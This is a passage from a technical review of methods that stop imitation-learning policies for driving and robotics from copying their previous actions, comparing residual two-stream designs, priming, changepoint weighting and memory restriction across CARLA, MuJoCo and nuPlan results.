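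Measurements suggest that $m_t$ contains less information about past actions than the history policy's features do, though probably still some. A small network trained to predict the previous action had a mean squared error of 0.0750 when given $m_t$ and 0.0483 when given the history policy's features. Chuang and colleagues do not report the error of a guess made without any features, so it is hard to say how much information remains. The adversary of Wen and colleagues met a stricter standard on Hopper, where it left the previous action no easier to predict than from the current action alone.

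### Which part of the design matters

Chuang and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time to find out what each contributes, and tested the resulting policies in dense traffic in CARLA. Each policy drove 25 routes in each of four kinds of weather, and a drive succeeded if the car finished in time without a collision. No policy received the car's speed as an input. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of successful drives out of 100, over three training runs.

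| Version | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| Single-frame policy | 13.1 ± 1.8 |
| History policy | 34.1 ± 7.5 |
| Full two-stream design | 52.0 ± 2.3 |
| Without the stop-gradient | 45.0 ± 5.3 |
| Memory stream trained on the current action | 41.3 ± 1.9 |
| Memory stream trained on the previous action | 47.0 ± 5.1 |
| Memory stream alone | 0 |
| Two streams that both see the history, no residual target | 23.7 ± 3.1 |

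Chuang and colleagues tried the memory stream alone in two ways, and neither completed a drive. In one, they added the predicted residual to the previous action. This is close to a copying policy by construction, since it repeats its last action whenever it predicts no change, and any error carries over into every later action. In the other, they trained a new controller on the already trained memory feature. They conclude that the residual target also discards information about the current scene, which the policy stream has to restore.

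Network size does not explain the result, because the larger network did worse than the ordinary history policy when both streams received the history (last row). Having the memory stream predict changes over more of the past did not help either. Successes barely changed, at 52.6, when it also predicted the difference between the current action and the one two steps back, and they fell slightly to 50.7 with four such targets.

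The theory does not easily explain the result for the memory stream trained on the previous action. A feature that encoded only $a_{t-1}$ would have the lowest possible score on the original goal and would give the policy stream exactly what it needs to copy, so this version should have been among the worst if the theory were the main explanation. But it gained 12.9 drives over the history policy, compared with 17.9 for the full design. The five-drive difference is only about 1.5 standard errors with three training runs each, so the experiment does not establish that the residual is a better target than the previous action. The evidence that the residual is a better target than the current action is firmer, because that gap is 10.7 drives and both spreads are small.

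The memory stream may help mainly by supplying an estimate of speed. In the driving experiments, it also learned to predict the car's speed, a technique from Codevilla and colleagues. Speed prediction made up 5% of the training loss, and the versions with other action targets kept this setup. Speed is the most valuable information missing from a single frame, so a memory stream that provides it could help whatever its action target. A version trained to predict only speed would test this, but Chuang and colleagues do not report one. Speed prediction cannot be the full explanation, because the two-stream design also helped in their MuJoCo experiments with images, where the loss had no speed term. It raised the reward from 614 to 800 on Walker2d and from 615 to 914 on HalfCheetah. The memory stream may have learned to estimate velocity there anyway, since velocity helps to predict how an action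 will change.

### Offering the network a better shortcut

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method called priming, which splits the network into two modules. The first module receives only the current frame and outputs a rough estimate of the action. The main module receives this estimate together with the full history and outputs the final action. Both modules learn to predict the expert's current action, and a stop-gradient prevents the main module's error from altering the first module.

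The main module can still copy the previous action because it sees every frame. Priming relies on the estimate being easier to use. The estimate is already an action and is often roughly right, whereas the module has to infer the previous action from seven frames of video.

A theorem supports this reasoning. Early in training, a wide neural network behaves much like a linear function of its inputs, even on inputs outside the range of the training data. Once the estimate is one of the inputs, relying on it is a linear solution, while inferring the previous action from pixels is not. The proof covers an idealized two-layer network at a particular point in training and assumes that the training and test inputs have the same covariance, which may not hold in rollouts. The argument also implies that priming should lose its advantage if a policy receives its own last command as an input, as Lee's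 drone policy did, because copying that command is just as linear as using the estimate.

Wen and colleagues used a small regression experiment to show how strongly the extra input steers training. They generated training data from $1.5x^5 + 2x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, where $1.5x^4 + 2x$ is almost the same, and tested the networks between 1 and 2, where the curves separate. A network given $x^5$ as an extra input followed the true curve, with a root-mean-square error of 0.243. A network given $x^4$ instead followed the wrong curve, with an error of 0.258 against that curve and 9.062 against the true one. Priming therefore pulls a network toward solutions based on the extra input, which can do harm if that input is poorly chosen.

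The driving results show both effects. In dense traffic, priming raised successful drives from 34.1 to 49.3 and cut the number of drives that ran out of time from 36.1 to 12.0. A car that stops and never restarts typically runs out of time. However, collisions rose from 30.2 to 39.4. The single-frame policy, which cannot estimate its own speed, crashed in 76.4 drives, so the primed policy seems to have picked up some of the single-frame policy's faults along with its tendency to start moving.

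Wen and colleagues tested a much simpler method, in which they trained a history policy and a single-frame policy separately and averaged their outputs. This achieved half of the gain in driving, with 41.7 successful drives. On HalfCheetah, averaging raised the reward only from 639 to 729, while priming raised it to 1448, so priming can do considerably more than mix two policies.

Other experiments support the intended mechanism. When the first module also saw the history, successes fell to 37.1, so the benefit depends on making the estimate without the history. Removing the stop-gradient lowered successes to 44.4. Wen and colleagues also kept the frames the same and replaced the estimate by hand, first with no throttle and then with the highest throttle in the demonstrations. The final action changed most when the car was pulling away and less once it was moving, so the current frame had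 the most influence where a copying policy gets stuck.

One of their variants bears on the puzzle in Chuang and colleagues' ablations. Its first module received the history, and its main module received the current frame and the first module's action. It completed 31.7 drives, slightly fewer than the history policy. Chuang and colleagues' memory stream trained on the current action has nearly the same layout, yet completed 41.3. The main difference is that Chuang and colleagues' design passes on an intermediate feature instead of a finished action. A copying network's finished action didn't help, but its intermediate features seem to contain something useful, most likely information about motion.

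### Freezing the history

Chuang and colleagues tested for copying by replacing every earlier frame with a copy of the current one, using held-out moments when the car was moving and the policy pressed the throttle. From these identical frames, a policy that copies its previous action will infer that the action was to stay put, and will stop. The two-stream policy stopped in 16.2% of cases, compared with 40.9% for the history policy and 23.0% for the policy with extra weight on changepoints. The researchers count these stops as errors because nothing in the scenes required the car to stop.

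But identical frames are also evidence that the car is stationary. A stationary car in the recordings usually has a reason to wait, which may be out of view, such as a pedestrian hidden by a van. A policy that weighs this evidence sensibly might stay put too. The altered frames also freeze all the other traffic, which is unusual on a busy road, so the policy's response may be weak evidence of how it normally drives.

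A low score is not necessarily good either. A single-frame policy completed only 13.1 drives, yet it would score exactly 0% because the test leaves its input unchanged. The test measures how much a policy depends on its history, so a low score could mean that the policy uses its history well or that it ignores it. The two-stream design would probably lower the score in either case, because it gives the current frame its own path to the output.

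The percentages also depend heavily on the details of the test. When Wen and colleagues ran it in 2022 on the same driving benchmark, their history policy stopped in 66.4% of cases and their primed policy in 27.9%. Both papers report 34.1 successful drives for the history policy, so the difference between 66.4% and 40.9% probably comes from the choice of frames or how small an output counted as a stop. The relative reductions are more comparable, at 58% for priming and 60% for the two-stream design.

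Behavior at traffic lights is better evidence because the right action there is clear. In dense traffic, Chuang and colleagues measured the share of each policy's intersection crossings that happened on a green light. It was 30.6% for the history policy, 42.1% for the policy with extra weight on changepoints and 66.3% for the two-stream policy. The two-stream policy responded much better to the current scene, but it still made about a third of its crossings without a green light.

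A better test of memory would use two real histories that call for different actions. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) built such a test for robot arms in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*. In one task, the robot takes a block off one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray. By then both trays are empty and the robot's current input is the same whichever tray the block came from, so it needs memory to know which tray is right. The researchers tested Mem-0, an existing robot policy with a memory of past frames. Its action differed between the two histories in all 64 pairs, but it reliably chose the right tray for both in only 20 pairs.

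A driving version of the test could use two recordings that end in the same frame, one in which a pedestrian has just walked behind a van and another in which the pedestrian has walked away. A policy that ignored its history or always repeated its previous throttle would act the same way in both cases. A policy that used its history correctly would slow down only when the pedestrian was behind the van.

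### A retest with less favorable results

Seo and colleagues tested both methods when they introduced their kernel penalty. The two-stream design scored below the plain history policy in all nine settings, often by a wide margin. It scored 15.8 on Walker2d with two observations, compared with 53.0 for the history policy, and 25.3 on the lane-following task in CARLA, compared with 52.5. Priming beat the history policy in only two settings, Walker2d with four observations (79.2 to 63.2) and lane following (58.2 to 52.5).

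They attribute the two-stream design's poor results to its objective, which does not penalize dependence on the previous action. That could explain why the design failed to help, but not why it did worse than the history policy, which has no such penalty either.

Their setup differed a lot from the original. They used small networks, and in eight of the nine settings the inputs were joint positions and similar readings instead of images. For lane following, they kept the image network fixed and trained on only 1,000 recorded steps, so the memory stream could not learn new visual features for detecting changes.

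The stop-gradient may be a larger part of the explanation. It prevents the policy stream's error from training the memory stream to supply either the previous action or velocity. If the residual target does not produce a good estimate of velocity, the policy has to act almost as a single-frame policy, and Seo and colleagues had deliberately removed velocity from the observations in most of these tasks. Priming lacks this weakness because its main module sees the full history, and it outscored the two-stream design in seven of the nine settings.

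Both exceptions were on HalfCheetah, where the two-stream design also came closest to the history policy, reaching about 86% of its score. Seo and colleagues note that the simulator's documentation and its model file describe the HalfCheetah readings differently. If the model file is right, the HalfCheetah observations still contained several velocities, which the policy stream could read from the current observation alone.

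## Giving more weight to the moments when the expert changes course

The residual target and priming both change the network. In 2021, Wen and colleagues, who attribute the repetition to the scarcity of changepoints, had proposed changing only how much each recorded frame counts in training.

### When copying has the lower error

Wen and colleagues start from the best possible copying rule, $\psi^*$, which predicts the expert's next action from the expert's earlier actions alone. For simplicity, they suppose that its squared error is 1 at every changepoint and 0 elsewhere, so its mean squared error equals the share of changepoints in the recordings, $\epsilon_{CP}$.

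They compare this rule with the policy that would earn the most reward in the environment, whose parameters they write as $\theta^{R*}$. That policy also has some error on the recordings, because the demonstrations are noisy, for example, or because the network cannot represent the ideal behavior exactly. Training favors copying when

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathcal{D}}(\theta^{R*}) > \epsilon_{CP}$$

Copying becomes more likely when the expert is smoother, which makes the right-hand side smaller, or when the task is harder, as in control from images, which makes the left-hand side larger. Wen and colleagues took the dataset, the network and the optimizer as given, so they could change only the right-hand side. Counting each changepoint several times raises it without collecting new data.

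They describe the argument as "not fully rigorous or comprehensive". The inequality compares two policies, but training searches over a vast number. They note in a footnote that some other policy might fit the recordings better than the copying rule and also earn more reward. They also assume that training can easily find the copying rule, which is plausible because the rule is simple.

### From prediction error to weight

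The method has four steps.

1. Train a small two-layer network to predict the expert's action from the expert's earlier actions, without any observations.
2. Compute this network's squared error on every recorded frame. Wen and colleagues call this the action prediction error:

$$\mathrm{APE}_t = \left(\psi^*(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \ldots) - a_t\right)^2$$

3. Convert the error into a weight $w_t$. A step function gives a fixed weight $W$ to the frames with the largest errors and 1 to all others. A softmax function makes the weight grow exponentially with the error and rescales the weights in each training batch so that they sum to 1.
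4. Train the history policy on the weighted loss:

$$\sum_t w_t\left(\pi(\tilde{o}_t) - a_t\right)^2$$

The small network is a copying policy, so its errors are largest on the frames where copying fails. With little data, it might memorize the changepoints, and its errors there would be small. Wen and colleagues therefore suggest training it on some of the recordings and using it to score the others.

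The first three steps took less than 15 minutes on their largest dataset, and the finished policy runs just like an ordinary history policy. For driving, they gave the 10% of frames with the largest errors a weight of 5, so those frames made up 36% of the total weight.

### A worked example

Suppose 10 of a recording's 1,000 frames are changepoints. Copying the previous action has an error of 10/1,000, or 0.010. A policy that drives well but imprecisely has an error of 0.030, so training on the unweighted loss favors copying.

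Now give each changepoint a weight of 5. The total weight is 990 + 50 = 1,040, and copying's weighted error is 50/1,040, or 0.048. If the good policy's error is spread evenly over all frames, the weights leave it at 0.030, and training favors the good policy. The two policies tie when

$$\frac{10W}{990 + 10W} = 0.030$$

which gives a weight of about 3.1.

The break-even weight depends on how the good policy's errors are spread, which was assumed to be even across frames. Changepoints are hard for any policy, so the good policy might instead have an average squared error of 0.5 there and make the rest of its errors elsewhere. Its unweighted error would still be 0.030, but the break-even weight would rise to 5. If its error at the changepoints were as large as the copying policy's, no weight would be enough, because its errors on the other frames would always keep its weighted error higher.

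The method also depends on selecting the right frames. With a threshold of 10%, the step function would select 100 frames in this recording, 90 of them ordinary. The weighted error of copying would then be 50/1,400, or 0.036, only slightly higher than the good policy's 0.030.

### Errors at changepoints and elsewhere

Wen and colleagues tested the method on the dense-traffic benchmark in CARLA, with the current frame and six earlier ones as input. They tested every policy both with and without the car's speed as an additional input. The table gives mean squared error on held-out expert frames. Changepoints are the 10% of frames with the largest action prediction error.

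| Speed given? | Policy | All frames | Changepoints | Other frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Single-frame | 0.0146 | 0.0422 | 0.0116 |
| Yes | History | 0.0140 | 0.0481 | 0.0102 |
| Yes | History, weighted | 0.0154 | 0.0373 | 0.0129 |
| No | Single-frame | 0.0499 | 0.1106 | 0.0432 |
| No | History | 0.0206 | 0.0759 | 0.0144 |
| No | History, weighted | 0.0149 | 0.0413 | 0.0120 |

When the policies received speed as an input, weighting lowered error by 22% at changepoints and, as expected, raised it on the other frames, by 27%. Those frames are nine times as numerous, so the overall error rose. The weighted policy still drove better, completing 43.4 of 100 test drives, compared with 33.0 for the history policy. As with the adversarial method, a designer who chose between the two policies by held-out error would have picked the one that drove worse.

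A high error at changepoints is weak evidence of copying by itself, because those frames can also be harder to predict. The single-frame policy isn't given the speed, so it can seldom infer its previous action, yet its error was 2.6 times as high at changepoints as elsewhere. The ratio was 5.3 for the history policy and 3.4 for the weighted one, so perhaps half of the history policy's excess comes from the difficulty of those frames.

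The results without speed do not fit the inequality well. The weighted policy had lower error than the history policy on both changepoints and ordinary frames. It also had lower unweighted error on the training data, at 0.0167 compared with 0.0217. The history policy was trained to minimize that unweighted error, so its training missed a better solution. Wen and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that rebalancing the data may have helped the optimizer avoid a shortcut.

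This is the case their footnote leaves open, in which a policy drives better than a copying one and also fits the recordings better. The scarcity of changepoints may therefore be harmful because it leads training to copying first, even when another solution has lower error. The theory behind priming is similar, and also concerns what a network learns early in training.

### Less distribution shift, but some copying left

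CARLA's expert is a rule-based program, so Wen and colleagues could compute what it would have done in every situation that a trained policy reached. They call the mean squared difference between the expert's actions and the policy's the rollout imitation error. When the policies received speed as an input, the error was 0.11 for the history policy and 0.07 for the weighted one. Without speed, it was 0.40 and 0.16, respectively.

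Errors in rollouts are still far larger than those on held-out recordings. The weighted policy's error was about 5 times as high with speed and 11 times as high without it, compared with 8 and 19 times for the history policy. The measure may exaggerate the differences between policies, because a car that never restarts at a green light adds the same error at every frame until time runs out.

They also measured how predictable actions were in rollouts. A higher error means less predictable actions. The last three rows show MuJoCo tasks with image inputs.

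| Setting | Expert | History policy | Weighted policy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, speed given | 0.0160 | 0.0097 | 0.0119 | 35% |
| CARLA, no speed | 0.0160 | 0.0074 | 0.0131 | 66% |
| Hopper | 0.0086 | 0.0061 | 0.0075 | 56% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0981 | 0.0586 | 0.0900 | 79% |
| Walker2d | 0.0247 | 0.0074 | 0.0085 | 6% |

In every setting, the weighted policy's actions were less predictable than the history policy's and more predictable than the expert's. Walker2d was unusual because reward rose by a quarter, from 614 to 769, while the actions became barely less predictable. Either the measure misses much of what changed, or the weighting helped for some reason other than reduced copying.

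Chuang and colleagues object that weighting individual frames still lets the past action influence the output, whereas their own design is meant to prevent this. Their frozen-history test partly supports the objection, because weighting reduced the wrongful stops but did not eliminate them. Weighting increases the penalty for copying, but a policy can still copy wherever doing so lowers its training loss.

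In a toy simulation with one car, one straight road and one traffic light, the history policy sometimes stopped at an apparently random place and never moved again. Weighting removed those failures. The success rate rose only from 95.1% to 97.8%, but the task was easy and left little room for improvement.

### Other ways to choose the frames

Machine learning has many older methods for imbalanced data, and Wen and colleagues tried three of them in place of the action prediction error.

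- **Bayesian changepoint detection** looks for moments when the statistical pattern of any time series shifts.
- **Action-frequency weighting** sorts the expert's actions into six clusters, meant to match maneuvers such as turning left or slowing down, and gives each frame a weight inversely proportional to the size of its cluster.
- **Boosting** trains a series of policies and each time raises the weight of the frames that the last policy got wrong.

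All three did worse than no weighting. The table gives results on the 100 test drives in dense traffic.

| Weighting | Successes, speed given | Collisions, speed given | Average km/h, speed given | Successes, no speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 | 52.1 | 11.8 | 25.7 |
| Action prediction error | 43.4 | 42.6 | 14.9 | 36.8 |
| Bayesian changepoints | 28.7 | 36.7 | 10.1 | 20.0 |
| Action frequency | 20.3 | 26.0 | 9.2 | 14.7 |
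| Boosting | 3.0 | 19.3 | 1.9 | 10.0 |

The three alternatives had fewer collisions when speed was given, mainly because the cars didn't travel as far. The boosted policy covered only a tenth of the distance to its goals.

The traffic-light recording from earlier in the report shows the problem with weighting frames by action frequency. Its 200 braking frames would each get a weight of 1.5, and its 100 throttle frames a weight of 3. The only changepoint, frame 201, is a throttle frame, so the error from copying the previous action rises from 0.0033 to 0.0050. If the car instead drove for 100 frames and then braked for 200, the changepoint would be a braking frame with the lower weight, and the error would fall to 0.0025. Weighting by frequency would therefore reduce the penalty for copying at the moment when the driver has to brake.

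The same problem appeared in a stronger driving system. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) studied a network that chooses a target speed from eight classes. The standard class weighting gave the most common class, a target speed of zero, a weight of 0.29 and some of the higher speeds weights above 4. Removing the weights raised the average driving score from 82 to 85 on 400 short routes. Zimmerlin and colleagues explain that the zero-speed class mixes redundant frames, such as a long wait at a red light, with some of the most important, such as braking for a pedestrian. A low weight on the whole class makes it easy for the network to ignore short episodes of braking.

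Wen and colleagues do not explain in detail why the other two methods failed. A general changepoint detector does not take copying into account, so it may flag a shift that the earlier actions already predict, or miss a brief change that they do not. Its shortfall of about four drives when speed is given is also within the spread between training runs. Boosting's failure is more puzzling. A copying policy's errors fall largely on the changepoints, so the first round of boosting should pick out similar frames. But each further round raises the weights again for any frame with a large error, whatever the cause, so some weights probably became extreme.

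### Weights that are too steep, and labels that are wrong

The main method also did poorly with extreme weights. If the weights are nearly flat, the policy behaves like the ordinary history policy. If they are too steep, it fits the changepoints at the expense of the ordinary frames that make up most driving. Wen and colleagues found that with a high enough $W$, the car sometimes could not follow its lane.

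They report that good settings were easy to find. Weights of 4, 5 and 6 in CARLA gave success rates of 41.9%, 43.4% and 41.3%, and the reward on Walker2d stayed between 724 and 769 as the softmax setting varied over a fivefold range. But these are small steps around values already known to work. The choice of function mattered more. On HalfCheetah, the softmax function raised the reward from 615 to 819, while the step function lowered it to 470, with a wide spread between runs.

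They chose the settings by the reward that the policies earned in the environment, so tuning required rollouts, as it did for the kernel penalty. They used the same step function, with a weight of 5 on the top 10%, for driving and for all the MuJoCo tasks. A designer without a simulator could therefore try it as a default, although the HalfCheetah result shows that it can do harm.

The method can also give a high weight to wrong labels. If a human driver's foot slips, or a sensor records a false value, the earlier actions will not predict the recorded one, and the method cannot tell that frame from a real changepoint. Wen and colleagues did not encounter this problem, but their experts were a rule-based program and policies trained by reinforcement learning. It should be more common with human demonstrations, which contain hesitations and slips.

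### Later uses of the idea

Lee applied the weighting to the drone policy that copied its last velocity command. The larger the gap between the last command and the expert's next one, the more likely Lee was to sample that training frame, up to ten times the minimum probability. The training data included the original demonstrations and three rounds of expert queries.

The weighted policy still copied its previous command. Swapping the last command between expert frames changed the output by a median of 0.88 metres per second, about the same as the 0.85 measured before any remedy, while swapping the camera image changed it by 0.03. The weighted policy completed 28 of 180 missions, while an unweighted policy trained with a single round of expert queries completed 38. That difference could be chance (p = 0.16), and the two policies also differed in how much data they had and how heavily the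 queried frames counted.

The drone's commands may have had too few abrupt changes for the method to use. On expert frames, the last command was typically within 0.02 metres per second of the next one, which gives a sampling weight of only 1.2. A frame needed a jump of 0.9 metres per second to reach the maximum weight of 10. A driver can switch from brake to throttle in an instant, but a drone following a smooth path changes course gradually, so its commands, recorded 50 times a second, differ little from one to the next. Copying the last command therefore causes a small error on almost every frame and a large error on only a few.

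Dropping ordinary frames has much the same effect as giving the others more weight. Zimmerlin and colleagues kept every frame in which the target speed changed by more than 0.1 metres per second from the previous frame, or the direction of the planned path by more than 0.5 degrees. These made up about 40% of the data. They kept a random 14% of the rest, so frames with a change counted about seven times as much as those without. This halved the dataset, and the driving score on hidden test routes rose from 5.2 to 5.6 when they trained for twice as many passes. They filtered the data to remove redundancy, and such a small gain is little evidence about copying. The result does show that most uneventful frames can be removed from a policy's training data without making it drive worse.

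Recent work on robot arms also weights frames unequally, but by other criteria. *Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) uses the gap between the robot's command and its measured state. This gap can be large when the arm is pressing against something, as when inserting a cable. All the weights are at least 1, as in the step function, so no frame counts for less than it would without weighting. The method also handles action chunks, which Wen and colleagues did not have to consider. Many robot policies now predict these sequences of several future actions, and the same frame appears in many overlapping chunks. A frame keeps its weight in every chunk that includes it.

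*AttenA+* (2026) gives more weight to slow movements and less to fast ones, because robots tend to slow down when they grasp or place an object. For the car at the red light, that rule would give more weight to the long wait, when repeating the previous action is always right.

*Where Small Mistakes Matter* (2026) instead tries to score how much harm a small error would do in each situation. In a task with a hammer, the score rises as the gripper lines up with the handle just before the grasp. The score depends on reliable estimates of how well the task will go after each action, whereas the action prediction error needs only the recorded actions. The two measures can also pick out different frames, since a gripper that approaches a handle smoothly may produce no changepoint.

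## Restricting what the policy remembers

Extra weight on changepoints increases the penalty for copying, but the policy still receives all the information it needs to copy. A blunter remedy is to withhold the input that the policy misuses. The crudest version removes every past frame, and the most selective keeps only the few past moments that matter for the task.

### Single-frame policies

A single-frame policy can rarely copy its previous action, but it also loses the information in earlier frames. It did worse than the history policy on most of the MuJoCo tasks and in Chuang and colleagues' dense-traffic tests.

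The designer can often supply the missing quantity directly. In Wen and colleagues' 2021 driving tests, a policy that saw only the current frame did about as well as one that also saw six earlier frames and was trained with extra weight on changepoints. Both policies received the car's speed. But speed is also a clue to the previous action, and Codevilla and colleagues found the inertia problem in a policy that saw one image and the car's speed.

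In some tasks, no instrument shows what the robot has already done. Mark and colleagues trained a robot to find a key hidden in one of six drawers, and the version that saw only the current frame repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer. In another task, the robot had to move two handfuls of marshmallows and then press a button, but it sometimes pressed the button after moving only one. A count of completed handfuls would fix this, but keeping it would require some form of memory.

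### Hiding past motion at random

Dropout is a compromise that hides the past in some training examples and shows it in others. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used it in *ChauffeurNet*, a driving network for the self-driving car company Waymo. They trained the network on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of continuous driving. The network receives overhead drawings of the scene, one of which shows the car's own past positions as a trail of dots.

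They warn that the network can learn to just extend the trail. For example, it may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the trail shows the car already slowing down. In a rollout, the trail comes from the network's own driving, so the car would never start slowing down for the sign.

Half of the training examples omitted the car's past positions and kept only its current one. The network then had to predict the expert's path from the road, the signs and the other traffic. The input still included the past positions of other vehicles, which showed how the traffic was moving.

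Copying still works on the other half of the examples. A network can detect whether the trail is present, so it could learn to use the scene when the trail is missing and to extend the trail otherwise. The trail is always present in rollouts, so such a network would keep copying. Dropout therefore helps only if the network also uses what it learned from the examples without a trail when the trail is visible.

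Wen and colleagues tested dropout in 2020 on their six MuJoCo tasks, along with a recurrent network. The table gives average reward per episode.

| Task | Single-frame policy | History policy | History policy with dropout | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | 830 | −311 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 315 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 367 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −75 |
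| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 190 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 830 |

Dropout did worse than the plain history policy on every task except Humanoid. They explain that dropout suits cases where the misleading information is in a single input, as in Bansal and colleagues' trail. In the MuJoCo tasks, information about the previous action is spread across all the numbers that describe the earlier joint positions. A dropout layer normally hides individual numbers at random. If the earlier observation had ten numbers and the layer hid each with a probability of one half, it would hide all ten in only about one example in a thousand. In the rest, the remaining numbers would still give clues to the previous action.

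That explains why dropout failed to help, but not why it did worse than the single-frame policy on five of the six tasks. A likely cause is that dropout corrupts the velocity estimate. The policy has to infer velocity from the difference between two observations, so a joint position that dropout sets to zero looks like a sudden, violent movement. Hiding the whole earlier observation would avoid this and be closer to what Bansal and colleagues did.

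### Why a recurrent network did not help

A recurrent policy did clearly worse than the plain history policy on most tasks, and its small leads on Hopper and HalfCheetah were well within the spread between training runs. A recurrent network reads observations one at a time and carries forward a fixed-length list of numbers, called its hidden state. This limited space might have been expected to make the network drop irrelevant details, and Wen and colleagues compare it to a natural information bottleneck.

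Limiting the embedding's size does not determine what the network discards. The network learns to keep whatever lowers the imitation error, and the previous action lowers it a great deal while taking up little space (just three numbers in Hopper). The KL penalty that the same researchers used, by contrast, penalizes every detail the embedding carries, even when the embedding has unused capacity.

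Copying probably does not fully explain the recurrent policy's results. On Ant, the recurrent policy scored −311 and the single-frame policy scored 1300, although the recurrent policy could have matched that score by ignoring its memory. Difficulty in training the recurrent network may have contributed as much as copying did.

### Removing a driving planner's knowledge of its own car

Many driving planners take a map, a list of nearby road users and the car's own state as input instead of camera images. They output a path for the next few seconds, which a separate controller follows. Their input represents past motion as explicit numbers, so a designer can remove it without changing the other inputs.

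In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) removed information about the car's own motion from the planner's input piece by piece. They used nuPlan, a benchmark with about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. Each planner received up to two seconds of other road users' past motion and planned eight seconds ahead.

The benchmark gives scores from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely the plan matches the recorded drive. The closed-loop scores come from 15-second rollouts in which the other vehicles either replay their recorded paths or react to the car.

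| What the planner receives about its own car | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Current position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| Position, heading and speed | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| The above and acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
| The above and steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |

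The planner that received the vehicle's past motion as input matched the recordings best but drove the worst. Limiting its input about the vehicle's own state to position and heading lowered its open-loop score by 9 points but raised its score in replayed traffic by 25.

Adding the current speed to the planner's inputs lowered both closed-loop scores by about 4 points, so a planner can learn a shortcut even without history as input. Cheng and colleagues demonstrated this in a left turn, where changing the steering-angle reading from 0.15 to 0.5 radians made the planned path leave the road.

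Giving the nuPlan planners the car's speed made them worse, which seems to contradict the CARLA tests, where hiding the speed made a single-frame policy far worse. The results probably differ because the networks output different things. The CARLA policies choose the throttle and brake, and the right choice depends on speed. The nuPlan planners output a path, and the controller that follows it already has the car's speed.

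Removing past motion also accounted for only part of the improvement. Cheng and colleagues augmented the training data by shifting the car's position and providing a path back, so that the planner would learn to recover from small errors. Without augmentation, the position-only planner scored 71.86 in replayed traffic, 6 points higher than the planner with past motion, which scored 65.84. With all the augmentations, the position-only planner's score rose to 81.35, while the other planner's was almost unchanged at 65.14.

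### Dropout for the car's own state

Speed and acceleration matter for a safe and comfortable ride, so Cheng and colleagues looked for a way to keep them as inputs. Their state dropout encoder turns each reading into a separate item, and the network combines these items through attention, a learned weighted average. During training, every item except position and heading has a fixed probability of being removed. Because the encoder hides whole readings, it avoids the problem of partly hidden joint positions.

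Removing each reading with a 75% chance during training raised the score of the planner with all the readings from 83.19 to 86.48 in replayed traffic and from 74.79 to 80.59 in reactive traffic. Lower rates changed the replayed-traffic score little, to 81.70 at 25% and 83.71 at 50%. Dropout therefore worked best in replayed traffic when it came close to removing the readings altogether. At a rate of 75%, the network sees speed, acceleration and steering angle together in fewer than 2% of training examples, if each removal is independent.

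The gain over the position-only planner was also small, at 0.5 points in replayed traffic and 1.2 in reactive traffic. On a set of difficult scenarios, dropout scored 4 points higher in replayed traffic and 1 point lower in reactive traffic. Its clearest advantage was 6 points in the open-loop score, which is a poor measure of driving ability.

*Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) later introduced a diffusion policy called Diffusion Planner. In its tests on nuPlan, state dropout reduced the shortcut, but discarding speed, acceleration and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning) altogether worked better.

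How useful the car's own state is to a planner depends on how the planner learns. In *DriveMLP*, Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) trained planners with and without this information and tested them in replayed traffic.

| Network | Training | Score without own state | Score with own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Behavior cloning | 54.90 | 53.64 |
| Transformer | Behavior cloning | 61.25 | 54.76 |
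| Small network | Reinforcement learning | 78.79 | 90.38 |

The reinforcement learning version was trained in simulation and rewarded for staying close to the expert's recorded path. The same readings that lowered both cloned planners' scores raised this version's score by almost 12 points. Removing them from a cloned planner to avoid a shortcut therefore also removes useful information.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CarPlanner*, found the same pattern with dropout. Randomly hiding past positions and current speed raised a cloned planner's score from 91.51 to 92.72 but cut a reinforcement-learning planner's from 94.07 to 89.51. They argue that reinforcement learning deals with the shortcut by itself, because its reward reflects what the car should achieve. The lower score may have another cause, since hiding the inputs also made it harder for the planner to estimate future reward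 during training, and its loss more than tripled.

The shortcut was hard to notice on older benchmarks because planners that used it scored well. *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes AD-MLP, a planner with no cameras or other sensors to perceive the road. It used only the navigation command and the car's own state and past path, yet it achieved competitive open-loop scores on nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving recordings. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, leaves out most scenes in which holding a constant velocity works well. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) still lists copying the expert's previous action and relying on the car's own state among the faults of learned planners.

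### Keeping only key events

A planner can drive without a record of its own past motion, but a robot searching for a key has to keep track of which drawers it has already opened. Big Picture Policies (BPP), a method by Mark and colleagues, therefore gives a diffusion policy only the current frame and a few past keyframes, which show moments such as a drawer opening.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, picks the keyframes. Once a second, the system sends it the current and previous camera images with a yes-or-no question written for the task. Let $\phi(o_t)$ be 1 if the answer at time $t$ is yes and 0 if it is no. An event can last for several seconds, so BPP keeps only the frame at which the answer changes from no to yes, called the rising edge:

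$$\mathcal{K} = \{t : \phi(o_t)=1 \ \text{and}\ \phi(o_{t-1})=0\}$$

If the model's six successive answers are no, yes, yes, yes, no and yes, the policy receives the second and sixth frames. Two events count separately only if there is at least one no between them.

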